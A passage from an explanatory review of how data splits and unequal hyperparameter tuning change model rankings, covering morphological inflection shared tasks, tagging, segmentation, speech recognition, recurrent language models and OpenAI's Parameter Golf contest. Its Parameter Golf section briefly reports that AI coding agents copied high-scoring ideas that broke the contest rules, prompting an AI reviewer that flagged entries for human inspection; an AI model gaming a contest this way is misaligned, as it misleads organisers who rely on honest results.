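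Averaging over languages hid further disagreements. The average ranking barely changed with training size. It was CLUZH (beam), CLUZH (greedy), transformer, baseline with small training sets, and the transformer moved up to second with large ones, which reversed one of the six pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.67). Yet in every language the ranking differed between the two sizes. This criterion is strict, since swapping the two versions of CLUZH would count as a difference, but the winners varied too. With large training sets, CLUZH (beam) came first in German, Spanish and Turkish, the transformer in Arabic and Swahili, and the non-neural baseline in English. With small ones, the baseline came first in English, German and Spanish, although it had the lowest average across the six languages. On some other benchmarks, rankings have agreed much better between training sizes.

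The 2022 shared task, which used overlap-aware splits in 33 languages, is a more extreme example. Kodner and colleagues reported these average accuracies for three of the entries with large training sets.

| Entry | Seen feature sets | Unseen feature sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 88.1 | 55.9 | 71.3 |
| CLUZH | 89.8 | 47.9 | 67.9 |
| OSU | 88.2 | 8.9 | 46.7 |

OSU inflects a word by analogy with a training word that has the same features. If there is none, it returns the lemma. On a test set with only feature sets seen in training, all three entries would have scored within two points of one another, with CLUZH first and OSU slightly ahead of UBC.

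UBC won with a transformer modified to keep better track of positions near the end of a word, where suffixes go. The team also trained it on synthetic examples, which improved its scores considerably, so it would be hasty to credit the win to the architecture. CLUZH's entry combined several networks.

### The dispute over unseen words

Researchers agree that these systems struggle with unseen feature sets, but have disagreed about unseen lemmas. Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2021), in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, argued that seen lemmas had made the shared tasks look nearly solved. Their example is the German noun "Kind" (child), whose plural is "Kinder". A system that has seen "Kinder" can easily produce the dative plural "Kindern". Without that form to build on, "Kinden" and "Kinds" look just as plausible.

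They therefore split the data for the 90 languages of the 2020 competition again, keeping all forms of a lemma on the same side. They retrained three of the top four systems and their own simple recurrent network, with these average accuracies in percent.

| System | Original split | Lemma split |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpin (recurrent, multilingual) | 90 | 76 |
| CULing (transformer) | 88 | 63 |
| Baseline transformer | 90 | 53 |
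| Simple recurrent network | 85 | 39 |

The average drop was 30 points, though it was only about ten for languages with plenty of data. The largest drop was 95 points, by one system on one language. A few months earlier, *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?* (2021) had also concluded that shared lemmas hid how hard the task was. Its title refers to an experiment in which children inflected invented words such as "wug".

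The new split changed the scores more than the ranking. DeepSpin stayed at the top and the simple network at the bottom, but the baseline transformer fell from a tie for first place to 23 points behind DeepSpin. When Goldman and colleagues grouped the results into nine language families, DeepSpin was the best system in two families on the original split and in all nine on the lemma split.

This doesn't establish that recurrent networks generalise better than transformers. DeepSpin was trained on many languages together, which may have helped it with languages that had little data. CULing and the baseline transformer had very similar hyperparameters, but CULing learned to inflect from any form of a word instead of only from the lemma, so the ten-point gap between them on the lemma split probably comes mostly from how they were trained. Using the same hyperparameters for every network would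 not settle which architecture generalises better either. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) does this for five models and lists it as a limitation.

Kodner and colleagues (2023) found a difference of less than two points between seen and unseen lemmas. They suggest that their disagreement with the earlier study may come from the splitting methods, feature overlap that the earlier study did not measure, or the choice of architectures. They also describe the earlier result as a 95% drop, but that was the worst case. The average drop was 30 points, and this is the result that needs explaining.

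Their own results for individual systems support the explanation from architecture. On items with seen feature sets in the overlap-aware splits, the transformer was more accurate on seen lemmas than on unseen ones, by 7.8 points with small training sets and 3.2 with large ones. CLUZH (beam) was less accurate on seen lemmas, by 4.9 and 3.5 points. The small average difference combines these opposite effects. It is odd for a system to do worse on words it has seen in training. The seen lemmas may more often have been common words, which tend to be irregular, but the study did not test this.

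### Explaining the 30-point drop

Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*, designed an experiment to separate the two kinds of overlap. They used 36 languages with 7,000 training items each and drew five splits per language. In every test set, half the items had a lemma seen in training, and on average 99.5% had a feature set seen in training. Each trained system was tested on both halves, so differences in training data could not explain the gap between its scores on them.

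| System | Seen lemmas | Unseen lemmas | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6 | 75.8 | 16.8 |
| CLUZH | 92.1 | 83.2 | 8.9 |
| DeepSpin | 91.9 | 83.8 | 8.1 |

The average drop was 11.3 points, so unseen lemmas do matter, though much less than the earlier figure suggests. The ranking reverses completely (Kendall's tau of −1), but two unrelated rankings of three systems would be exact opposites one time in six, and several of the differences are under a point. The transformer's result is more convincing, because the model is level with the others on seen lemmas and more than seven points behind them on unseen ones.

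The earlier experiment had compared networks trained on different data. On average, its lemma split had only 3.5% fewer training items than the original split but about 29% fewer distinct lemmas, because nearly all the lemmas had appeared in the original training data. Payne and Kodner show that accuracy on unseen lemmas falls with the number of training lemmas, especially for the transformer, and conclude that the smaller number of lemmas inflated the reported drop.

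But by their estimate, it added only 2.5 points on average, and 4.9 for the transformer, so most of the gap between 30 points and 11 must have other causes. The 2021 study included many languages with very little data, and its median language had 141 training lemmas, compared with 1,015 in the newer experiment. It also included the simple recurrent network, which lost 46 points. When Payne and Kodner repeated the older experiment on three language families, with CLUZH in place of CULing and the simple network, the average drop was 16.5 points.

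It is less clear why the 2023 study found almost no drop. Payne and Kodner suggest that a familiar lemma may help only when the feature set is also familiar, and half the items in an overlap-aware test set have unfamiliar feature sets. But in the 2023 results, the transformer was still about seven points more accurate on unseen feature sets when it had seen the lemma, which counts against this explanation.

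### The 2023 competition

The 2023 shared task, described in *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2023 Shared Task 0* (Goldman, Batsuren and colleagues, 2023), adopted the lemma split for all 26 of its languages, with 10,000 training items in each. The top three entries, all transformers from the University of Illinois, averaged between 84.0% and 84.3%. The task's baseline transformer came fifth with 81.6%.

Japanese accounts for nearly all of the baseline's deficit. Written Japanese uses thousands of characters, and many of those in the test words did not appear in training. The teams that entered neural systems replaced unseen characters with placeholders, then put the originals back. The organisers' baseline had no such step and scored 26.3% on Japanese, while the winner scored 94.9%. Without Japanese, the baseline would have come second, about 0.1 points behind the winner.

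## Splitting words into morphemes: random against deliberately shifted test sets

In word inflection, overlap-aware sampling reversed the order of the two leading systems, but this doesn't show that the new order was better. A shifted test set can give a more realistic score without giving a more trustworthy ranking. Researchers have compared these two effects most directly in morphological segmentation, which divides a word into morphemes, its smallest meaningful parts. Given "avocados", a system should return "avocado" and "s". The dispute behind this work began with another task.

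### Six taggers on twenty random splits

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers usually compare English taggers on Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, using one standard split into training and test data. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) suspected that taggers had become fitted to the quirks of that split. They chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018 and got six to run. Only the newest, Flair, was a neural network.

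On the standard split, the six taggers ranked in the same order as published, and every difference was significant. Gorman and Bedrick then retrained them on 20 random splits and used McNemar's test, a form of the sign test, to compare them. They did the same with OntoNotes, which contains much of the same text, relabelled by a single annotator. The last two columns count the random splits on which the second tagger did significantly better.

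| Pair | Lead of the second on the standard split (points) | Wins out of 20, Penn Treebank | Wins out of 20, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 0.68 | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

Most of the ranking held up, even for some very small gaps. The exception was Stanford's lead over LAPOS, which reversed on two of the Penn Treebank splits and 14 of the OntoNotes splits. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that such a system is overfit to the standard split, and recommended random splits for comparing systems.

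Another possible explanation is that random splits removed some of the cases in which Stanford was better, though the study did not test this. Stanford's advantage was largest on words absent from training, where it scored 90.6% and LAPOS 88.7%. Random splits put sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets, so the test set contains fewer surprises. In the standard split, for example, "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set.

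### The objection that random splits are too easy

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits also overstate performance on new data. On seven language tasks, they compared random and adversarial splits with new samples from similar sources, such as Xinhua news agency text for a tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal and a later day's tweets for emoji prediction.

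Scores in the table are the share of a simple baseline's errors that the system removes. The last row shows error instead, so lower is better.

| Task | Random split | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
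| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Estimating translation quality (error) | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples in all seven tasks. Adversarial splits gave closer estimates in five, but still overestimated performance in four. Søgaard and colleagues therefore recommended using several independent test sets where possible, and several biased splits otherwise.

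They have much less evidence about rankings, only one pair of taggers, with and without a final layer that chooses neighbouring labels jointly. The version with the layer scored higher on random splits (0.962 against 0.952) but lower on the Xinhua articles (0.927 against 0.930). They did not report how the version without the layer did on adversarial splits, so we don't know whether those splits would have predicted the reversal.

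Estimating a score and ordering systems are different problems. As a rough model, suppose that

score of system i on test set j = aᵢ + dⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the general ability of system i, dⱼ is how easy test set j is for every system, and eᵢⱼ is how well test set j suits system i in particular. When two systems are scored on the same test set, dⱼ cancels out of the difference between their scores. An adversarial split can correct an over-optimistic score by lowering dⱼ, but it improves the ranking only if it favours the same systems as the data they will eventually be used on.

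### Building an adversarial split

The Wasserstein distance measures how different two distributions are by the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Finding the split that maximises this distance is intractable for large datasets, so Søgaard and colleagues approximate it. They pick an item at random, put it and its nearest neighbours in the test set, and train on the rest. They repeat this from other starting points and average the results.

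A small example has six words, two of which will form the test set: walk-ed, talk-ed, walk-ing, talk-ing, un-kind and un-fair. If every two different morphemes are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance is the share of probability that must move to make the morpheme frequencies in the training and test sets match.

| Test words | Distance between training and test morphemes |
|---|---|
| walked, talking | 0.50 |
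| walked, talked | 0.75 |
| unkind, unfair | 1.00 |

In the first split, "walk", "talk", "-ed" and "-ing" each make up a quarter of the test morphemes and an eighth of the training morphemes, so half the probability must move to make the two distributions match. In the last split, the training and test sets share no morphemes, so all of it must move. The other four words don't contain "un-", so a system trained on them has little basis for splitting it off. The method would find this split if it started from "unkind", whose nearest neighbour is "unfair". Starting from "walked" would give a distance of only 0.75.

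A test set that differs more from the training data isn't always harder. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a software library with 31 ways to split data. One of them divided SST-2, a sentiment dataset, into mostly short training sentences and longer test sentences. A classifier could tell the training and test sentences apart almost perfectly, but the sentiment model handled short and long sentences about equally well, so its accuracy did not fall.

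A harder test set may also leave the ranking unchanged. On scanned documents, Larson and Shah compared LayoutLMv3, which uses text, layout and image, with ResNet-50, which uses only the image. LayoutLMv3 led by 4.3 points on random splits and by 12.3 and 13.7 points on two kinds of adversarial split. They built the adversarial splits from image features, which may be why the image-only network's score fell more.

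### Fifty small datasets per setting

In *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation*, Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2022) measured how much model rankings vary in 11 languages when the data changes only by chance. For each language and dataset size, from 500 to 4,000 words, they drew 50 datasets from the available words and averaged each model's results over five random splits per dataset. They then checked how often the ranking on the first dataset recurred.

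They compared seven models. Five were conditional random fields (CRFs), statistical models that label each letter as the beginning, middle or end of a morpheme. These differed only in how many previous labels they considered, from none to four. The other two were Morfessor, an older segmentation method, and a small recurrent network.

The full ranking on the first dataset held for between 2% and 56% of the 50 datasets, depending on the setting. The lowest figure came from Russian with 2,000 words, where 2% means that only the first dataset itself had that ranking.

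In that Russian setting, four of the CRFs and the recurrent network averaged between 74.9 and 75.5 points of F1, a score that combines the share of predicted morphemes that are correct with the share of true morphemes the system finds. Each model's standard deviation across datasets was 0.65 to 0.85 points. Five nearly equal models can finish in 120 different orders, so rankings would rarely match exactly even in a good experiment. The simplest CRF averaged 59.6 and Morfessor 36.5, and neither was ever the best. A single small dataset was therefore enough to rule out these two models, but not to rank the other five.

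### Nineteen languages and a sample held back

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, tested whether random or adversarial splits give rankings that hold on new data. They used 19 languages from ten families. Ten of the languages were indigenous or endangered, and the datasets ranged from 595 words of Hupa to 10,040 of Zulu. The models were a CRF, an LSTM (a recurrent network), a standard transformer and a much smaller transformer.

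For each language, Liu and Dorr held back between 10% and 50% of the words as a new sample. They divided the rest into training and evaluation sets at a ratio of nine to one, three times at random and three times adversarially. They trained the four models and checked whether they ranked the same on the evaluation set and the new sample. With ten new samples of each of five sizes, the design gives 2,850 comparisons for each kind of split. They then repeated everything with new samples drawn adversarially.

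| New sample | Split of the remaining words | Average difference in F1 between evaluation set and new sample | Same ranking on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.00 | 91.47% |
| Random | Adversarial | 0.05 | 90.26% |
| Adversarial | Random | 0.15 | 78.67% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 0.09 | 75.79% |

The difference of zero in the first row is unsurprising, because the evaluation set and the new sample are both random draws from the same word list. The last two rows show that when the new sample was unlike the training data, adversarial splits estimated the score better but slightly less often predicted the models' correct order.

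Liu and Dorr conclude that random splits give more reliable rankings, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of comparisons. On random new samples, the advantage of 1.21 percentage points amounts to about 34 comparisons out of 2,850, which could easily arise by chance even if all the comparisons were independent. The advantage of 2.88 points on adversarial samples would be harder to attribute to chance if the comparisons were independent, but many share a new sample and all of them come from just 19 word lists. The study's regression analysis tested F1 scores, not agreement between rankings. A safer conclusion is that adversarial splits showed no advantage for ranking.

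Changing the new sample affected agreement far more than changing the split. When the new sample was adversarial, agreement fell by about 13 points for random splits and 14 for adversarial splits.

### An easy contest

The four models were also unusually easy to rank. The CRF led the second-best model by about 0.12 F1 on average, while scores mostly varied by less than 0.03 between datasets of the same size. The small transformer and the LSTM had similar scores in the middle, and the standard transformer was well behind.

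The two most common rankings differed only in whether the small transformer or the LSTM came second, and Liu and Dorr counted them as the same. The agreement figures therefore mostly measure whether a clear winner and a clear loser kept their places. They don't show which kind of split is better at ordering two similar models.

Scores were closer in some languages. In Zulu, the largest dataset, the CRF scored 0.85 and the LSTM 0.84. In Popoluca, with 898 words, the CRF scored 0.88 and no neural network exceeded 0.60. The CRF's advantage may shrink as training data grows, but comparing different languages can't establish this.

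The training setup probably contributed to the gap too. Liu and Dorr gave the neural networks default settings and had no validation set for tuning. With half the Hupa words held back, only about 270 remained for training. The small transformer beat the standard one by about 0.12 F1, so the defaults clearly did not suit every network. In Liu and Prud'hommeaux's earlier study, which included nine of the same languages, the recurrent network had fewer units per layer and was much more competitive with the CRFs. On Russian, it averaged less than a point behind the best CRF. Liu and Dorr's result is therefore weak evidence that CRFs beat neural networks at this task in general.

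All the words for each language also came from one domain. A newly collected test set, like those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet discussed below, measures performance on new data more directly than an adversarial sample, which is an artificial substitute.

When models perform similarly, using more splits is likely to help more than using a different kind of split. When Eve and colleagues compared BERT and XLM-RoBERTa on Yelp reviews, averaging over 20 splits recovered the reference order of mean accuracy in 56% of runs. A single split recovered it in 24%, and a single split with extra test data in at most 18%. Even 56% is little better than a coin toss, so sometimes the models should be considered tied. Szymański and Gorman (2020) allow for this with a Bayesian method that uses cross-validation on several datasets to estimate the probability that each of two models is better or that they are practically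 equivalent.

### Held-out speakers

Speech recognition shows how misleading the score on a single shifted test set can be. Researchers usually test a recogniser on speakers absent from training, and when there are only a few speakers, the result depends heavily on which ones they hold out. In *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2022) tried ten ways of splitting data in five languages with little transcribed speech. They measured the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words per 100 spoken.

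Error rates for the easiest and hardest speakers differed by 54.7 points in Fongbe and 12.7 in Iban. They varied much less across random splits, and each random split gave roughly the average rate for all held-out speakers. Adversarial splits of the transcripts were generally no harder. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend random splits for estimating performance when speakers are few.

We can't extend this result to rankings, because the study used only one network design. If a speaker is equally difficult for every recogniser, holding that speaker out changes all the scores but not their order. Random splits could still favour designs that better exploit familiar voices.

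### Matching the shift to the intended use

More recent studies compare rankings under shifts that people expect in practice, and suggest that the kind of shift matters more than how hard it makes the test. In *Beyond Random Splits*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 12 architectures to predict how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. Their benchmark is large, with 718,800 drug–protein pairs, so a shortage of test items can't easily explain the ranking reversals.

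Chung and colleagues tested the networks on molecules with unfamiliar core structures, molecules from unfamiliar chemical clusters, unfamiliar proteins, and unfamiliar molecules and proteins together. The two chemical shifts gave similar rankings (Kendall's tau of 0.79). Agreement between the core-structure test and the protein test was only 0.39, and between the core-structure test and the combined test it was −0.55. One architecture came first in the first three tests and last in the combined one. That reversal persisted when they retrained representative networks with new seeds for the initial weights. A researcher who chose an adversarial split because it looked demanding could easily choose the wrong architecture for the actual task.

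Random splits can also fail badly. The 2026 paper *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* compares 112 hyperparameter settings on sensor data. Median precision on random splits was 0.992, which leaves little room to distinguish good settings. The random-split ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 0.33 with the ranking on new devices and 0.30 with the ranking on new people. The new-device and new-people rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, so each predicted the other much better than the random-split ranking did.

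In recommender systems, a common split tests models on each user's last action, even though the training data may include other users' later actions. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a more realistic split that trains on the past and tests on the future. When three neural architectures were ranked under many settings, the rankings from the two splits had an average Kendall's tau of 0.71 over eight datasets. The order was usually similar when the comparison included only each architecture at its best settings and a simple non-neural method. The disagreements were more serious for choosing hyperparameters than for choosing an architecture.

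A small official test set may contain both a shift and a lot of noise. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares 96 configurations on interview data and reports a tau of 0.49 between their cross-validation and official-test rankings. The best configuration in cross-validation came 20th on the official test. But the configuration that won the official test had only an estimated 32% chance of truly being the best, so the disagreement doesn't show that the official ranking was better.

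Larson and Shah warn of another risk, that someone can pick whichever of the many possible splits makes a particular model look good or bad. They recommend reporting random-split results alongside any others, together with the splitting method, its settings and the seeds used to draw the splits.

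## Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and Parameter Golf: equal tuning and record rules

Adding more splits does not help when one design has had better tuning than its rivals. Language modelling has a well-documented example of this problem and a recent attempt to set rules for declaring a winner.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, based on the words before it. Researchers traditionally score such models by perplexity:

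perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p)

Here N is the number of words in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. The average in the exponent is in nats, and reducing it by 0.005 nats lowers perplexity by about 0.5%.

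For years, researchers compared language models on two small corpora. The Penn Treebank, the source of the tagging data discussed above, has about 1 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) in its language-modelling version. WikiText-2, taken from Wikipedia, has about 2.5 million. Each has one standard split, with training and test text from the same source.

### Retuning three recurrent networks

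By 2017, several new recurrent networks had beaten the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tests whether the new architectures were the reason. It compares the LSTM with the Recurrent Highway Network, which takes several processing steps per word, and with NAS, a network found by an automated search through thousands of candidates.

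They gave all three the same limits on the number of weights and tuned them with Google Vizier, a program that uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next. Vizier adjusted the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the share of weights used to represent words, and several kinds of dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen values in the network to zero during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the training text.

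For one LSTM, the search took about 1,500 trials. A grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters would have needed 15,625. (The paper says nearly 8,000, because it calculates 6⁵ instead of 5⁶.)

The table gives test perplexities for networks with about 24 million weights, except that the published LSTM had 28 million.

| Architecture | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned |
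|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

On the Penn Treebank, the LSTM went from last in the published ranking to first after retuning. Only one of the three pairs kept its order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.33.

To measure the noise, Melis and colleagues retrained their best networks with new seeds for the initial weights. Scores varied by about 0.4 points on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2. Allowing for other sources of noise, they considered a gap of 1.0 reliable. The LSTM's lead over the Recurrent Highway Network is well above 1.0 on both corpora.

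The LSTM's advantage over NAS is less clear. On the Penn Treebank, the winning LSTM had four layers and NAS had one. With one layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and NAS scored 59.7. On WikiText-2, a one-layer LSTM led by 3.9 points. The automated search had selected NAS for its performance on the Penn Treebank, so its design may be fitted to that corpus, but Melis and colleagues say they would need to test deeper versions to be sure.

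The comparison wasn't perfectly equal either. On these two corpora, it included LSTMs of three depths but only one depth for each rival. Its Recurrent Highway Network took five processing steps per word, compared with ten in the published version. But another team independently tuned an LSTM to 57.3 on the Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2, confirming that the older published scores had greatly underestimated the design.

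### How unequal tuning looks like a better architecture

A network with 24 million weights has about 24 weights for every token in the Penn Treebank. It can memorise much of its training text, so its score depends heavily on regularisation, which is dropout and other methods that discourage memorising. Removing one kind of dropout raised the best LSTM's perplexity from 58.3 to 64.5 and the Recurrent Highway Network's from 62.2 to 71.7. Both increases are larger than the 3.9-point gap between the two architectures when they use that dropout.

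Good settings for one small corpus can also be poor for another. A one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on WikiText-2 with settings tuned on the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned on WikiText-2. With the Penn Treebank settings, it would have ranked last in the table above.

Researchers usually try many settings while developing a new architecture, and they may copy the older design's score from an earlier paper. Melis and colleagues think this probably explains why the LSTM gained more from retuning than the Recurrent Highway Network did. If the retuned scores approximate the best each design can do, the published gap divides into two parts:

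published gap = gap after retuning + difference in improvement from retuning

69.0 − 65.4 = (58.3 − 62.2) + (10.7 − 3.2)

3.6 = −3.9 + 7.5

The Recurrent Highway Network's published lead of 3.6 points was therefore a 7.5-point advantage from having been set up better, minus a 3.9-point deficit that appeared after retuning. The 7.5 points include changes in depth and other details as well as hyperparameters. More training runs with the published settings would only have measured the misleading 3.6-point gap more precisely.

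Regularisation mattered less on Enwik8, a larger corpus with 90 million training characters. There the LSTM and the Recurrent Highway Network tied at 1.30 bits per character with 46 million weights, and NAS scored 1.33. The comparison did not test each design at its best, because Melis and colleagues trained for about a tenth as long as the original Recurrent Highway Network study, which had reached 1.27.

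### From small corpora to a small budget

Transformers have since replaced these recurrent networks as the standard design, and researchers train them on far more text. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) evaluates language models on educational web pages, long documents, code and text in eight languages. Researchers now use WikiText mainly for testing. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) reports WikiText perplexities between 16.5 and 20.2 for models trained on about 100 billion tokens.

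OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest opened on 18 March 2026 and was scheduled to end on 30 April. It limited model size and training time instead of data. Entrants had ten minutes to train a language model on eight H100 chips, and the compressed weights and training code together had to fit within 16 MB. The data came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. *Parameter Golf FineWeb Export* lists 15.3 million training documents and 50,000 validation documents.

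The organisers scored entries in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the validation text using the model's predictions, with lower scores being better. Unlike perplexity per token, bits per byte can be compared fairly between models that tokenise text differently. The official ranking used scores on the validation set, which was fixed and public.

### The record rule and how OpenAI applied it

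The published rule required a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, with a p-value below 0.01. Entrants typically showed this with three training runs. The rule made it hard to claim a record with one lucky training seed or an improvement too small to matter. Entries that only made the code faster were exempt from the significance test.

Training noise was small, partly because the validation set had 47.9 million tokens, about 19 times as many as all of WikiText-2. The discussion under *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix* (cocohearts, 2026) lists six runs of one record-setting entry, three of them by an independent participant. The six scores ranged from 1.0597 to 1.0621 bits per byte, with a standard deviation of 0.0009.

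Even so, the differences between the final records were small compared with this noise. In late April, cocohearts, a maintainer of OpenAI's leaderboard, applied a p-value cutoff of 0.25 instead of 0.01. The table lists the leaderboard's last five records, including one dated 1 May.

| Date | Bits per byte | Improvement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | 1.06108 | 0.00037 | 0.188 |
| 29 April | 1.05943 | 0.00165 | 0.034 |
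| 30 April | 1.05855 | 0.00088 | 0.063 |
| 30 April | 1.05759 | 0.00096 | 0.011 |
| 1 May | 1.05651 | 0.00108 | 0.014 |

A participant's conversion in the same discussion implies that 0.005 nats was about 0.0023 bits per byte. None of these five records met either part of the published rule. With a cutoff of 0.25, an entry exactly as good as the current record has a one in four chance of passing. So the order of neighbouring records near the top is uncertain, but the total improvement over these five steps is 0.0049 bits per byte, about five times the standard deviation between runs.

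Some earlier records were better supported. On OpenAI's list, the step from 1.0798 to 1.0758 had a p-value of 0.001.

### What more training runs could not rule out

A p-value from three runs doesn't account for how many other variants the entrant tried. *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows* (cocohearts, 2026) records a dispute about this over the winning entry. The entrant had filed six variants shortly before the deadline, then completed the tests and kept one. Another participant objected that this was selection after the fact. The entrant replied that the variants tested two known changes on two existing entries, and that the other five had been closed for technical reasons. The maintainer accepted the entry.

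If six variants were equally good and each had three runs with the spread seen above, selecting the best average would typically make the result look about 0.0007 bits per byte better than its true value. The winner's margin was 0.0011. This possible selection effect makes the reported p-value harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that luck decided the contest, since the author gave reasons for rejecting the other variants.

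OpenAI independently reproduced the entries on its record leaderboard. Repeating the training runs can reveal whether a result was lucky, but not whether repeated tuning fitted the designs to these particular 50,000 documents, which is a form of test-set reuse. The large validation set limits that risk, and the evidence below from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet addresses it directly.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a version of the contest with a separate test set. An agent trains a compact model on a supplied WikiText corpus, and the benchmark scores the model on a held-out test split from WikiText-103.

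The Parameter Golf audit also found direct train-test overlap. One entry's author had prepared the data with a default setting that put 40,000 of the 50,000 validation documents into the training set. Another participant noticed because the training log listed 1,499 data files instead of the usual 80. The maintainer left the entry out of the rankings.

The overlap may not have helped much. The excluded entry's reported score was 1.05670 bits per byte. The eventual winner used the same training code on clean data, with a changed compression setting, and scored 1.05651. A small model trained for ten minutes has little opportunity to memorise so much text.

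### What won, and what coding agents changed

The winning score of 1.0565 was 13.7% below the starting baseline's 1.2244. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* credits some of the strongest results to careful tuning of existing components. It also highlights quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits), new ways to represent text, changes to attention, and reusing layers. Some entries used test-time training, which updates the model on validation text it has already been scored on.

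Even the scoring method made a large difference. The baseline processed the text in separate blocks, so words near the start of each block had little context. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that overlapping the blocks lowered the score by 0.032 bits per byte, about 30 times the winner's final margin, without any change to the trained model.

OpenAI ran a separate track for more experimental entries. Half of those on its leaderboard beat the baseline, a deliberately simple transformer that scored about 1.22 bits per byte, and the best reached 1.12. OpenAI concluded that alternatives could sometimes compete with transformers, but the best record entries were still 0.06 bits per byte ahead of the best experimental one. That gap doesn't measure the difference between architectures alone, because the record entries had also benefited from a great deal of shared tuning.

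Most entrants mentioned using AI coding agents. According to OpenAI, agents made experiments cheaper and helped more people take part, but many submissions were small variations on the current leaders. Agents also copied high-scoring ideas that broke the rules. At times the organisers received hundreds of submissions a day, and they built an AI reviewer to flag entries for human inspection.

Agents are also good at the kind of search that Melis and colleagues did with Vizier. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents make about 10,000 runs in a related contest to train a language model in fewer steps. The agents lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, and were especially good at trying hyperparameters and combining known methods. Researchers could use agents to tune old baselines properly, but the comparison could become even less equal if they use them only on their own new design.

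### Whether the records ranked architectures

The records ranked complete packages of an architecture, its training recipe, a way to compress the weights and a way to process the validation text. The 27 April record in the table, for example, combined a new attention component with a correction for compression errors, a different file-compression method and nine hyperparameter changes. Its score doesn't measure how much the attention component contributed.

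Paudel and Sheshappanavar tried to separate these effects by analysing 1,430 scored submissions. For each of 84 techniques, they compared the average score of entries with and without it. Most of the apparent benefits nearly disappeared among the 429 entries scoring below 1.10. Techniques that became popular late often looked good only because the entries using them had inherited earlier improvements.

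They report one large exception. N-gram backoff, which combines a neural network with a table of frequent word sequences, kept an advantage of 0.080 bits per byte among the competitive entries. Every entry in the comparison scored below 1.10, so those using the method must have averaged below 1.02, far better than the official winner. The estimate therefore rests largely on scores that OpenAI never verified and should be read with caution.

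The results for non-transformers are also hard to interpret. Entries using Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent alternative to attention, did slightly better than other competitive entries, but their best reported score, about 0.998, was unverified. Entries using state-space models, another family of recurrent designs, averaged 0.156 bits per byte worse than the rest across the whole dataset. That comparison mixes experimental prototypes with highly tuned transformers, so it doesn't show that state-space models are worse.

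Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that progress at the top came less from new architectures than from methods outside the neural network. They note a similar finding by Narang and colleagues (2021), who tested dozens of published transformer modifications under matched conditions and found that almost none reliably beat the original design. To isolate a technique's effect in Parameter Golf, researchers would need to rerun entries with and without it, keeping everything else the same.

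*Metriplector* (2026) compares a new architecture, based on equations from physics, with the starting baseline. It reports 1.182 bits per byte for the new model and 1.224 for the baseline, and acknowledges that the new model used about twice as much processor time, although it trained on fewer tokens. The paper also gives the leaderboard's best score at the time, 1.119, and attributes the difference to techniques "orthogonal to architecture". Those techniques had improved the transformer by more than twice Metriplector's lead over the baseline, so a fair comparison would need to apply them, where possible, to both designs.

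## Medical image segmentation: which datasets can tell methods apart

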